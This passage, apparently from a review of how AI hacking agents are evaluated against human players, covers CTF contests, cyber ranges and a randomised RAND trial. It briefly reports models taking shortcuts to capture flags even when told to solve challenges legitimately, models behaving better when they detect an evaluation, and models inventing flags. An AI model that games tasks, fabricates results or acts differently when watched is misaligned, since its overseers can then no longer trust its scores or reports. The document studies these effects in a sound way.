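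Standard measures were not enough to compare the models in the company scenario. The smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 and removed malicious software that Opus 4.6 left in place, but it also left stolen passwords unchanged and locked itself out. Ranking the models by detection speed alone would have put the smaller one first, even though Opus 4.6 protected more machines.

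In the military scenario, the smaller model matched Opus 4.6 and stopped the attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute its success partly to protections already in the network. The same defender can therefore perform very well or very badly depending on how well the network is already protected.

### What an attacker's score means

When a defender is present, the attacker's score measures the difference between two players. A simple model, similar to the one behind chess ratings, gives the attacker a strength a and the defender a strength d. The attacker's chance of success is

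p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − d))

Suppose last year's attacker has a strength of 1 and last year's defender a strength of 0. This year, both are stronger by 2:

| Attacker | Against last year's defender | Against this year's defender |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 73% | 27% |
| This year's | 95% | 73% |

The result depends only on the difference between the attacker's strength, a, and the defender's strength, d, so evaluators cannot determine how strong either player is by matching the same two repeatedly. If they always matched the newest attacker with the newest defender, they would measure 73% in both years and might conclude that nothing had changed, even though this year's attacker would defeat almost any network with last year's defence.

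Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider it an advantage that attackers and defenders can improve together, because the range doesn't become too easy and need replacing. This makes the range useful for training and for comparing attackers in the same year. To measure progress over time, however, evaluators also need opponents that stay the same. They could keep an old defender, with its exact model version, prompts and access rights, and test each new attacker against it. A model with downloadable weights would be a sensible choice, since a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers. After a few years the old defender would be too weak to challenge new attackers, so evaluators would have to introduce a stronger one and run some attackers against both.

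A single strength rating for each player may still be too simple. One defender might update software quickly but never change stolen passwords, while another does the reverse. An attacker that relies on stolen passwords would beat the first and perhaps lose to the second, while one that relies on software flaws might have the opposite results. Which attacker is better then depends on the defender, and an average over several defenders depends on which ones the evaluators chose.

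Evaluators should also report whether the company's services stayed available, since a defender can keep the attacker's score low simply by disconnecting machines.

The evidence is mixed on whether attackers and defenders gain equally from better models. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a study by Balassone and colleagues of contests in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time. The study found no statistically significant difference between the two sides, though it may have been too small to detect one. However, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

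A range can hide this imbalance by giving the defending agent unrestricted control of every machine. Testing the same attacker against several defences would be more informative, such as one that can act immediately, one that must wait ten minutes for a person's approval, and one that can only send alerts. If the attacker succeeds only when the defender has to wait, a faster approval process might improve security more than a better defending model.

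## Humans and AI agents on the same tasks

The Zero Energy results include no human attackers, but other researchers have given people and programs the same tasks. They did this first in small simulators, then in hacking contests and a trial at RAND. The people and programs usually differed in several other ways, such as how long they worked and whether they could practise.

### Early comparisons in simulators

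In their 2024 study with 120 human participants, Du and colleagues asked whether a program could learn to defend a CybORG network the way people do. Their program was a cognitive model (a simulation of human memory), not a language model. It stored each experience as a situation, an action and a result. In a new situation, it recalled similar ones, with older memories fading, and chose the action with the best remembered results.

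Each person played 7 games of 25 turns against one of two scripted attackers, Beeline or Meander. Each of 40 copies of the model played 2,000 games against each attacker. Both people and the model lost more points to Beeline, the more direct attacker, and improved more against it. People learned more efficiently, as each made only 175 decisions in total, while each copy of the model made 50,000 against each attacker.

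In the study, the model's average learning curve had a similar shape to the human one. But two groups can have similar averages while making quite different decisions, and Du and colleagues left comparing individual decisions for later work. They also don't describe the participants as security professionals, so the results mostly show how people learn an unfamiliar game.

In another 2024 study, *Out of the Cage*, Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues tested language models as attackers in Microsoft's CyberBattleSim and in their own simulator, NetSecGame. People played only NetSecGame, where the attacker had to find a particular piece of data on a small network of five servers and one office computer, then send it to a machine on the internet. The attacker chose from five kinds of action, such as scanning a network or exploiting a service, without having to type real commands.

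Eight human experts played 22 games. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, played 30 games of up to 60 moves and won them all. Players earned 100 points for a win and lost one point for each move. The experts averaged 82.32 points, or 17.68 moves per game, and the agent averaged 83.10 points, or 16.9 moves.

The game was too easy to reveal much about skill. A program that chose actions at random, but never repeated one, won 55% of its games within 60 moves. The experts also averaged almost three games each and noticed patterns, such as which part of the network mattered, while the agent started every game afresh. Against a simulated defender, the agent won 83% of its games on the small network and 50% on a larger one, but no people played against the defender. Rigaki and colleagues call the human test informal. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and both simulator studies are mainly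 of historical interest.

### Agents among thousands of human teams

Contests provide far more human results, but it is often unclear whether a result came from an autonomous agent, an assisted player or an unassisted player. An autonomous agent works without human help once it has started. An assisted player is a person who uses AI for anything from explaining an error message to attempting the entire challenge. An unassisted player uses no AI.

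Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report on two contests in March 2025 with special tracks for AI teams. Their organisation, Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI, ran the tracks with Hack The Box. The first contest, AI vs. Humans, lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges, all in either cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Players could solve them on their own computers, which made it easier to connect an agent. The organisers aimed for a difficulty at which AI would solve about half.

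Four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. The best of them, CAI, finished 20th, behind 19 human teams, because ties went to the faster team. Petrov and Volkov place CAI in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, but 245 of those teams solved nothing, and some may never have started. CAI was in the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge.

Because so many players scored near the maximum, the contest became largely a race. The agents were about as fast as the best human teams, whose members credited their speed to long experience of contests. Anthropic reports that its model Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for roughly the first 17 minutes. Several copies of Claude worked on different challenges at once, so the human team was racing another team that could add members very easily.

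Preparation made surprisingly little difference to the three agents, which all solved 19 challenges. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, an individual entrant spent 17 hours on another agent, and Palisade used Claude Code with little more than suitable instructions. Perhaps a simple setup was enough for puzzles of this kind.

The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was much harder for the agents. It had 62 challenges and attracted 18,369 people in 8,129 teams. CAI solved 20 challenges and came 859th, ahead of about nine in ten teams. The best of Palisade's three agents solved only five. About two-thirds of the challenges required players to interact with another machine, which Palisade's scaffolds weren't designed to do.

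*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI was in 22nd place when its developers stopped it after three hours. The human teams carried on for days, so CAI's final rank of 859th compares its three hours of work with everyone else's work over the whole contest. Neither rank shows how CAI would have done with the full time.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who work for the company that makes CAI, tried to answer that question for another contest. CAI joined on day 51 of 64 and finished 21st of 635 teams after 24 hours of work spread over 60 hours. They estimate that about 20 more hours would have brought it level with the leaders. This assumes that CAI would have kept up its pace, but it had presumably already solved the challenges it found easiest. In the Dragos contest on industrial security, CAI kept running after about 20 hours but gained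 no more points.

The players in these contests were also self-selected. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, and none accepted. Most of the AI teams volunteered without a targeted invitation, so better agents may not have competed. The human players ranged from casual entrants to professionals, so beating 90% of the teams does not mean an agent would beat 90% of security staff.

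This matters for the time horizon that Petrov and Volkov calculated from Cyber Apocalypse. They estimated that the agents could solve half of the challenges that take a median participant about an hour. They measured human time from when somebody first opened a challenge until they submitted the flag, so it may have included meals, sleep and work on other challenges, which would make the tasks look longer and the agents more capable. The estimate stayed at a similar order of magnitude when they used only the faster human teams.

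### The same models as assistants and as agents

A later university contest allows a closer comparison between assisted people and autonomous agents, because both could use the same models. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-hour event with 95 participants. Its 17 challenges were new and unpublished, so neither people nor models could know the solutions in advance. Forty-one participants joined the study and got a chat assistant with a choice of models. The researchers gave the same challenges to 12 agents, each pairing one of four scaffolds with one of three Claude models that were also available to the participants.

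The best agent, a company's security agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. Claude Code with the same model would have come third. The model mattered a great deal, since the best agent's scaffold scored only 1,100 points with the older and smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

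The best agents therefore got more out of these models than most of the human teams did. Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to poor prompts and missing context. Many participants with little expertise kept rewording the same request for the answer, while some beginners asked the assistant to explain things and then solved challenges they couldn't have solved alone. The agents also had the advantage of running their own commands and getting up to three attempts at each challenge, with a larger budget each time.

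The human competitors were fairly inexperienced. Of the 41 people in the study, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never played in a CTF. The other 54 participants were outside the study, so its chat logs don't cover them and can't be used to check whether they used AI. The agent that placed second was the best of 12, chosen after the results were known, and each agent had only one result, so luck may have played some part.

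The best agent did better still with occasional human guidance. Its developers returned to the five challenges it had failed and solved two of them this way. One challenge involved a program with a graphical window, which the agent couldn't open because its machine had no display. It used its whole budget trying to fix this. A person told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the code, and the agent did the rest of the work itself.

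The two extra solutions raised the agent's score to 5,700 points, more than any human team had. This is good evidence that small interventions can help an agent solve challenges it previously failed. However, the agent reached first place outside contest conditions, because its developers already knew which challenges it had failed and how, while the human teams got no second chance.

Agents did better than people at cryptography and forensics, where they could often write a short program and run it, but worse at reverse engineering, which required more tools and more changes of plan. A contest's choice of challenges can therefore affect which side wins.

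### Faster teams and a complete score

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, published in August 2026, reports the best-known comparison of this kind, in which teams with AI were faster but the best human team solved more challenges. The result comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest in November 2025. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that 120 teams with AI agents and 958 teams classed as human-only each attempted at least one of the 36 challenges.

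The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best team with AI solved 32. Among the top 5% of teams, those with AI were about four times as fast as human-only teams, judging by the median time to solve each challenge. Across all teams that solved challenges, teams with AI were 1.4 times as fast.

A comparison of the best teams favours the larger group. Suppose every team, with or without AI, had a 0.2% chance of solving everything. The chance that at least one team succeeded would be

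1 − 0.998⁹⁵⁸ ≈ 85% for the human-only teams

1 − 0.998¹²⁰ ≈ 21% for the teams with AI

Even if AI made no difference, a perfect score could therefore be more likely to come from a human-only team. The winning human-only team solved three challenges that no team with AI solved, which is more informative than its perfect score.

The difference in average performance depends on how one calculates it. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, those with AI solved 27% of the challenges and the others 16%, so the first group did about 1.7 times as well. But Hack The Box also advertises a figure of 3.2 times. This one includes active teams that solved nothing, who were more common in the human-only group. It is also an average of ratios, which gives hard challenges a lot of influence. In an invented example:

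| Challenge | Teams with AI that solve it | Human-only teams that solve it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Hard | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Average | 23% | 10.5% | 4 |

The average ratio is 4, but the average team with AI solves only 2.2 times as many challenges. Both figures are correct, and the second is closer to what most readers would understand by "solves more".

Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid a controlled comparison, but the teams chose whether to use AI, and those who could set up an agent may have been more skilled to begin with. The company sells training for people and AI agents, so it stands to benefit from its conclusion that employers should invest in staff who can work with AI.

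It isn't clear how much of the work people did in the AI group. Hack The Box says those teams had human oversight, and it calls the group both "AI-agent" and "AI-augmented". Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, whose agent CAI won NeuroGrid's $50,000 AI prize, present the contest as a test of autonomous hacking, but people can also steer CAI. The results therefore don't distinguish autonomous agents from people assisted by AI.

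The August report adds data from a company contest in 2026. Teams registered 93 agent accounts, of which 46 were active. Agent accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags. They appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams but only 33 of the top 100. Hack The Box acknowledges that this association doesn't prove that agents improved the results. In *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, Pogorelec (2026) writes that the teams that brought agents were those that least needed help.

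In the same series of contests, the median solution came 26.1 hours after the start in 2024 and 13.8 hours after the start in 2026. AI may well be one reason, but the challenges, the players and their other tools also changed, and the data can't separate these causes.

### Undeclared AI use

The number of agent accounts is a poor measure of how many people used AI, because a player can paste a model's answer into an ordinary account. Secret AI use is an even bigger problem in a group labelled "human-only", because it raises the group's results above what unassisted people would achieve and so reduces the measured benefit of AI.

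sylvie.fyi's *ritsec 2026* (2026) is an account by the person in charge of challenges at RITSEC CTF, a university event that banned players from using language models to solve challenges. The organisers disqualified more than 100 of about 800 teams. They looked closely only at the top of the scoreboard, so the real number of offenders was probably higher. Of the 50 highest-ranked teams in the world at the time, 36 took part, and all but 8 of those were disqualified.

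The organisers wrote some challenges that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but a model almost no time, then watched for suspiciously quick solutions. They also asked teams to explain how they had solved a challenge. The clearest sign that a team had used a model was an invented flag. A model that can't find the real flag may make up a plausible one, which a careless player then submits.

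These methods can miss careful cheats and catch innocent players, although the organisers reversed only one disqualification after about 20 appeals. Some teams didn't know that a member had used AI, so if a researcher had asked whether they were unassisted, their answer would have been honest but wrong. Another contest, KalmarCTF, had a separate scoreboard for teams that declared they had used little AI. This scoreboard had no prizes, which removed most of the incentive to lie.

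kabir.au's *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by an experienced player, argues that open scoreboards now partly measure how many agents a team can afford to run. This is one player's opinion, but it fits what happened at RITSEC. Contests from before capable models existed may therefore be a better source of unassisted human results, as long as the models being compared haven't learned the published solutions.

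### RAND's trial and the later agents

Researchers can avoid self-selection by randomly assigning who gets AI. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with half in each group. The participants, who were either novices or had technical backgrounds, attempted three end-to-end attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026.

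The differences between the groups were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not significant either.

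A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that AI was useless. Suppose 15 of 50 novices succeed without AI and 24 of 50 succeed with it, also a difference of 18 points. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 37 points, so the data would be compatible with no benefit and with a very large one. The trial was unlikely to detect a small benefit on the harder chains because nearly everyone failed them.

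The models also refused to answer some questions from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured the help people could get from these products, which may be less than the models were able to give.

In the later test, Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each of the same challenges in under an hour. The whole set cost less than $20, partly because one model reused another's progress. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, so the results strongly suggest that the challenges were within AI's abilities by April 2026.

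It is tempting to conclude that agents have overtaken assisted people, or that novices can now do what they couldn't do in 2025. But the second study had no new human participants, and several things changed at once:

| | Trial with people | Later test with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Available by August 2025 | Available by April 2026 |
| Form of the AI | Chatbot | Agent that runs its own commands |
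| Person in charge | Novice or technical participant | RAND researchers |
| Human role | Chooses and carries out every step | Starts the agent and deals with stuck programs |
| Comparison group | People without AI, chosen at random | None |

The university contest suggests that the ability to run commands explains part of the improvement, because agents there did well with the same models the students had. But it can't show how much of the change at RAND came from that ability.

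The researchers' role matters more for the claim about novices than for the agent's technical ability. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could solve these challenges. That is plausible because their instructions were simple, but no novice tried it. A beginner might not notice that a program had stopped responding, or might interrupt an agent that was making progress.

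A new trial could separate the possible causes of the improvement by randomly assigning novices to four groups, one for each combination of models (2025 or 2026) and setup (chatbot or agent). The main advantage would be running commands if both agent groups did well, or the newer models if both 2026 groups did well. A fifth group without AI would show how much novices can do alone, and running the agents without novices would show whether novices help or hinder them.

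### The comparisons side by side

| Comparison | Who played | What was equal | What was not | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CybORG game, 2024 | 120 people; 40 copies of a cognitive model | Network and attackers | 7 games per person; 2,000 per copy and attacker | People learned more efficiently |
| NetSecGame, 2024 | 8 experts; a GPT-4 agent | Type of network, goal and scoring | People could learn from earlier games | Almost equal (82.3 and 83.1 points) |
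| AI vs. Humans, 2025 | 403 registered teams, including 7 agents | Challenges and 48-hour limit | Team size, parallel copies and hours worked | 19 human teams beat the best agent, which beat most teams |
| Cyber Apocalypse, 2025 | 8,129 human teams; 4 agents | Challenges | Best agent stopped after 3 hours; the others lacked suitable tools | Best human teams; the best agent beat about 90% of teams |
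| University contest, 2026 | Mostly students, many with a chat assistant; 12 agents | Challenges and available models | Agents ran commands and had up to three attempts | One human team beat the best agent on points; the agent needed less time |
| NeuroGrid, 2025 | 958 human-only teams; 120 teams with AI | Challenges and 72-hour limit | Number of teams, self-selection and possible undeclared AI use | Best human-only team on challenges solved; teams with AI on speed and average success |
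| RAND trial, 2025–26 | 157 people, half with chatbots | Challenges; random assignment | Access to AI, as intended | No significant difference in completed attacks |
| RAND's later test, 2026 | Claude Code, compared with the people in the trial | Challenges | Models, ability to run commands and person in charge | Claude Code, on challenges solved and time |

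## Whether the same score means the same thing for a human and an AI agent

In the NetSecGame study, eight human experts averaged 82.3 points and an agent using GPT-4 averaged 83.1. That looks like a tie between equally able players, but the conclusion depends on an argument with four steps:

1. Both players attacked the same network.
2. Both had the same goal.
3. The same evidence, such as a flag, showed that they had reached it.
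4. Players who do equally well under these conditions are equally able.

Evaluators can check the claims about the network, the goal and the evidence. The claim about ability extends to what the players could do elsewhere, which is usually what an employer or a government wants to know.

### Objections to equal assessment

Humans and agents may use the same network in very different ways. A person looks at a screen and clicks, while an agent may have only a command line. An agent's tools can reasonably count as part of the agent, since nobody marks down a human tester for using good software. But the score then applies to a particular combination of model, scaffold and token budget. Changing the scaffold may alter an agent's abilities much more than switching laptops alters a human expert's.

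Players may also understand the same goal differently. Most people told to "find the flag" assume they have to break into the target. In Dreadnode's tests, many models took shortcuts until the instructions required a legitimate solution, and some continued even then. Clear rules and reviewing the transcripts deal with most of this problem.

People disagree about what a flag is evidence of. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes two ways of understanding the same scoreboard. One view is that only the result matters, and writing good prompts for a model is a skill like any other. The other is that a model's solution is counterfeit because the player skipped the struggle that builds practical knowledge. Which view makes sense depends on what the score is used for. A company that wants to know whether its login page is secure needn't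 care how an intruder got in, but a company that hires people for their CTF results cares how they got them, because it expects them to bring the same knowledge to other work.

Inferring equal ability from equal results is the weakest step. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving an AI system a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where it may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that researchers have to recheck a test designed for and checked on people before they read an AI system's score as a measure of the same trait. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that leading reasoning models have matched human accuracy while often relying on shortcuts that the test's designers did not intend.

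Sühr and colleagues are mainly concerned with traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality and intelligence. An agent's takeover of a network can be observed, whatever happened inside the model, so their objection has little force against a claim about that one network. It is much stronger against the conclusion that the agent has all the skills of a person who did the same.

### Matching hours with tokens

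A fair comparison also has to limit how much work each player can do. Human work is measured in hours and a model's work in tokens, and converting one to the other by cost makes the result depend on prices. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, put the cost of 30 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $30. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues valued an expert's time at $45 an hour, which they consider conservative. At those prices, an hour of the expert's time costs as much as about 45 million tokens. If the AI company halved its prices, that would rise to about 90 million tokens without any change in either player's ability.

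Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used their figure to compare the cost of drawing attack graphs, which map the possible routes through a network. Experts took 30 to 90 minutes for each of five exercises, and language models drew the graphs 62 to 450 times more cheaply. The comparison treated the experts' graphs as the correct answers, so it could not show that the models drew better ones.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Suppose evaluators now want to test a human expert at $45 an hour on the same range. They could match the players in at least three ways:

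| Matched by | What the human side gets | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One expert for 15.4 hours | Who reaches the goal sooner? |
| Cost | One expert for 3.7 hours | Who achieves more for the same money? |
| Best available setup | A team with the specialists, tools and time it wants | What is the most that each side can do at present? |

Whether evaluators match the players by time or by cost could decide the result. An expert who needed 12 hours would succeed if matched by time, but would run out of money in less than four hours if matched by cost.

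A company choosing between a human tester and an agent should compare them by cost, including the wages of the people who set up the agent and check its findings. A government that wants to know whether AI lets attackers do something new should compare the best human and agent setups, because hostile states already employ skilled teams. If it compared an agent only with one expert working for 15 hours, it might mistake what a good team can already do for a new danger.

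### One expert and many copies

Evaluators also have to decide whether one expert should compete with one agent or with several. Suppose an expert succeeds 60% of the time and an agent 20% of the time. If five copies of the agent make separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

which is slightly better than the expert's chance. The calculation assumes that the copies fail for unrelated reasons. If they all overlook the same weakness, five copies may do little better than one.

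A comparison of skill should match the best of five agents against the best of five experts. On the same assumption, at least one of the experts would succeed about 99% of the time. But an attacker can start five agents in a minute, while hiring five experts takes time and a lot of money. Comparing one expert with five agents is therefore still useful for estimating risk, as long as nobody presents it as a comparison of skill.

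### Memory and lookup

Denying internet access to both human and AI players affects them differently. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used published CTF solutions to write 3,992 questions about hacking techniques. Models of the GPT-4 generation did well on the multiple-choice questions, with more than 70% correct even in a relatively weak category, but much worse on open questions, where they had to work out which technique a situation required. Human players, as Ji and colleagues point out, often look up details in a browser, a blog or their own notes.

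Without the internet, a person loses a tool they normally use, while a model keeps everything it learned in training. But models can also benefit from looking things up. CTFAgent, built by Ji and colleagues, solved 73 of 100 challenges with a searchable collection of techniques and 59 without it. Newer models probably retain more from training and need less help. Evaluators could give both players the same offline library, although a person would need more time to read it.

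### What the score is supposed to measure

Even if evaluators have matched the resources sensibly, they still need to know whether the score reflects the ability they want to measure. The degree to which it does is the test's construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles about tests of language models, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading if construct validity is low.

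A test can have good construct validity for people but not for agents, because the same task can measure different skills in each. If a task uses a firewall's graphical settings page, for example, the people who fail are mostly those who don't understand firewalls, while an agent may fail only because it can't open the menu.

Item response theory, the exam method from which researchers derived time horizons, makes this problem easier to state. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the chance of success as

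p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ (theta) is the player's ability and b is the task's difficulty. This is the same curve as in the earlier model of an attacker and a defender, with a task in place of the defender. A player whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If ability is two points higher, the chance is 88%, and if it is two points lower, 12%.

Each task has only one b, whoever attempts it. To use the model for people and agents together, evaluators therefore have to assume measurement invariance, meaning that players of equal ability have the same expected score whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues use a stricter definition, which covers the whole distribution of scores:

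P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

If a test has invariance, evaluators who already know a player's ability should predict the same score whether the player is a person or an AI. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) argues that researchers must demonstrate invariance before interpreting a difference between two groups' scores as a difference in the underlying trait.

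Personality tests show how invariance can fail. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which three models tended to agree both with statements that indicate a trait and with statements that indicate its opposite. A total score can hide this contradiction, because agreeing with everything produces a result near the middle of the scale.

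### A tie that depends on the mix of tasks

Suppose a test has 10 reverse-engineering tasks and 10 tasks that require a graphical program. A human solves 5 of each, while an agent solves 9 of the first type and 1 of the second. Both score 10 out of 20. If they kept the same success rates on a different mix, the expected scores would be:

| Reverse-engineering tasks | Graphical tasks | Human | Agent |
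|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 6 |

Suppose a test has 20 tasks, r of which are reverse engineering. An agent that solves 90% of the reverse-engineering tasks and 10% of the others has an expected score of 0.9r + 0.1(20 − r), or 2 + 0.8r. A human who solves half of each type has an expected score of 10 for any r. The two tie only when r is 10, so they get the same score here only because the designers happened to include equal numbers of each type.

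A single ability can't explain these results. If both players had the same ability and every task suited them equally, the agent would have a 50% chance of solving each one. Its chance of solving at least 9 of the 10 reverse-engineering tasks and at most 1 of the 10 graphical ones would then be about 1 in 8,700.

Exam researchers look for such tasks by testing for differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) explains that this means checking whether a task is equally difficult for groups of equal ability. But researchers first need a way to tell which players are equally able. If evaluators judge ability by the reverse-engineering tasks, the agent is better and the graphical tasks are unfair to it. Judging by the graphical tasks instead makes the human better and the reverse-engineering tasks unfair to people. The 20 results alone can't show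 which tasks evaluators should use to judge ability.

At picoCTF 2024, a contest with 6,957 active teams, CTFAgent solved 19 of 46 challenges and scored 1,875 points, which put it in the top 24%. Ji and colleagues compared it with the human teams that had the same total and found that the agent did better in cryptography and reverse engineering but worse in web security and miscellaneous challenges.

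Human specialists and models both have uneven skills. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a general knowledge test with 1,763 questions about law and 303 about chemistry. A model good at law can get a higher average than one much better at chemistry. Separate scores for each skill avoid this problem. Anyone who needs a single score should choose a mix of tasks that matches the job. If three-quarters of a company's work is reverse engineering, the agent's 14-to-10 lead is relevant to that company.

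### Are the same tasks hard for people and models?

If a task's difficulty for people predicted its difficulty for models well, evaluators could use one scale for both. The best evidence that it does comes from software tasks, where Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time people needed accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' success rates.

The results for exam questions are less encouraging. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models questions that students had already answered, then used the Rasch model to calculate each question's difficulty for the models. The correlation with human difficulty was only 0.13 for a medical licensing exam and 0.39 for school mathematics, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more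 than 90% of the models. The reverse was rare, with most models failing at most 1.3% of the questions that students found easy.

The correlation is low partly because the test was too easy. Nearly every model answered most questions correctly, so the questions differed too little in difficulty to rank well. Li and colleagues also told the models to answer as weak students would, but this typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a model given such instructions is a poor substitute for a real beginner.

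*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the results of thousands of models on six sets of questions to calculate how difficult the questions were for models. Most human measures of difficulty had little relationship with difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps, for example, had a correlation of 0.49 with it in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. But these human measures, which also included school grade and question length, are only rough guides to what people find hard, so this is weaker evidence than student results would be.

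How difficult people find tasks may predict large differences in difficulty for AI better than small ones. In *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), the same kinds of task tended to be difficult for children and models, but the difficulty of individual questions within a task matched much less closely. Children did relatively better at addition and models at fractions. *HUME* (2025) found a moderate correlation of 0.52 across 19 combinations of text task and language. Kwa and colleagues used software tasks ranging from very short ones to some that took people more than four hours, and such a wide range makes a strong overall relationship easier to find.

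There is less evidence about hacking. *AIRTBench* (2025) tests whether models can attack other AI systems. No model solved the two challenges that took people about 2,440 and 2,100 hours on average, but three models sometimes solved one that took people about 1,300 hours. These times can hardly represent continuous work, since 2,440 hours is more than 100 days. On an easier challenge that took people 41.6 hours on average, models took 0.4 to 1.4 minutes.

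AISI considers human completion times an inexact predictor of AI performance, but more objective than the alternatives. They seem good enough for following a trend over many tasks, but are much less reliable for predicting whether an agent will complete a particular task that takes humans four hours.

### Practice, fatigue and consequences

Both people and models may have seen similar tasks before. A human expert may have practised on hundreds of old challenges, and it would be odd to count that against them. Remembering the exact solution is different, because it won't help with a new target. Evaluators can ask people which challenges they have seen, but a model can't reliably list its training data. The simplest way to keep either from relying on remembered solutions is to use new, unpublished challenges.

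Players may also behave differently because they know they are being tested. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites research in which models gave more socially desirable answers on personality questionnaires when they detected an evaluation, and the effect was stronger in more capable models. This is a reason to check whether agents behave better in cyber ranges than elsewhere, though it doesn't show that they do. People also know that an exercise isn't real, but their employers can often compare their conduct in it with years of ordinary work.

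An expert in the fifteenth hour of an attack may be too tired to interpret a scan that would have been obvious in the first hour. An agent doesn't get tired, but it may lose a password when its scaffold summarises the context. A test that allows only short sessions hides both problems.

A human score also depends on motivation. A volunteer who gives up after an hour may have lacked interest rather than skill, and a cash prize might have kept them working. Evaluators can pay participants for success and record why people stopped. Agents stop early too, but a better prompt may be enough to make them continue.

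Accountability matters most outside the test. A professional knows that they can lose their job or go to prison for attacking the wrong company. An agent can't be punished in this way, so the person or organisation that runs it has to prevent such attacks and answer for one if it happens. A score that counts captured machines doesn't measure this difference.

### What to report about the human players

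Whether an agent is "better than a human" depends on which human is meant. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), beginners took an average of 3 hours to solve one challenge, while experts took about 37 minutes. An agent that needed an hour would be faster than the typical beginner but slower than the typical expert. Petrov and Volkov therefore calculated their time horizon for several definitions of an expert, based on different shares of the top human teams.

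Many reports on AI tests don't describe the conditions under which people took them. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 tests for models that can interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, meaning results from people on the same test. Of those, only one stated a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution. Reports on cyber tests may be more or less complete, but missing time limits would matter at least as much there.

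*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has requirements that would also suit a cyber range. Evaluators should report:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the evaluators recruited them;
- the human results, with an explanation if the summary differs from the one for the model;
- the test conditions, including which resources people could use;
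- any differences between the human test and the AI test.

Under the standard, evaluators who have no human baseline should explain why and describe what they used instead, including how they obtained any expert estimates. A report that gives 20 hours as the human time for a range would, under such a rule, have to state whether somebody measured that time or experts estimated it.

Recruiting experts is expensive, and some researchers have tried using language models to simulate human participants. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such simulations with published studies of people's attitudes and behavior regarding security and privacy. The 12 models had average scores of 50 to 64 out of 100 for agreement with the human results, and newer or larger models were not reliably better. The studies did not involve hacking,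 but the results are a reason to keep testing real people.

### How the US Army qualifies its agents

US Army Cyber Command goes beyond comparing scores and gives AI agents human jobs. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a unit of about ten people, to build and train the agents. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, the agents' jobs include developer, data engineer, host analyst (who examines individual machines) and exploitation analyst.

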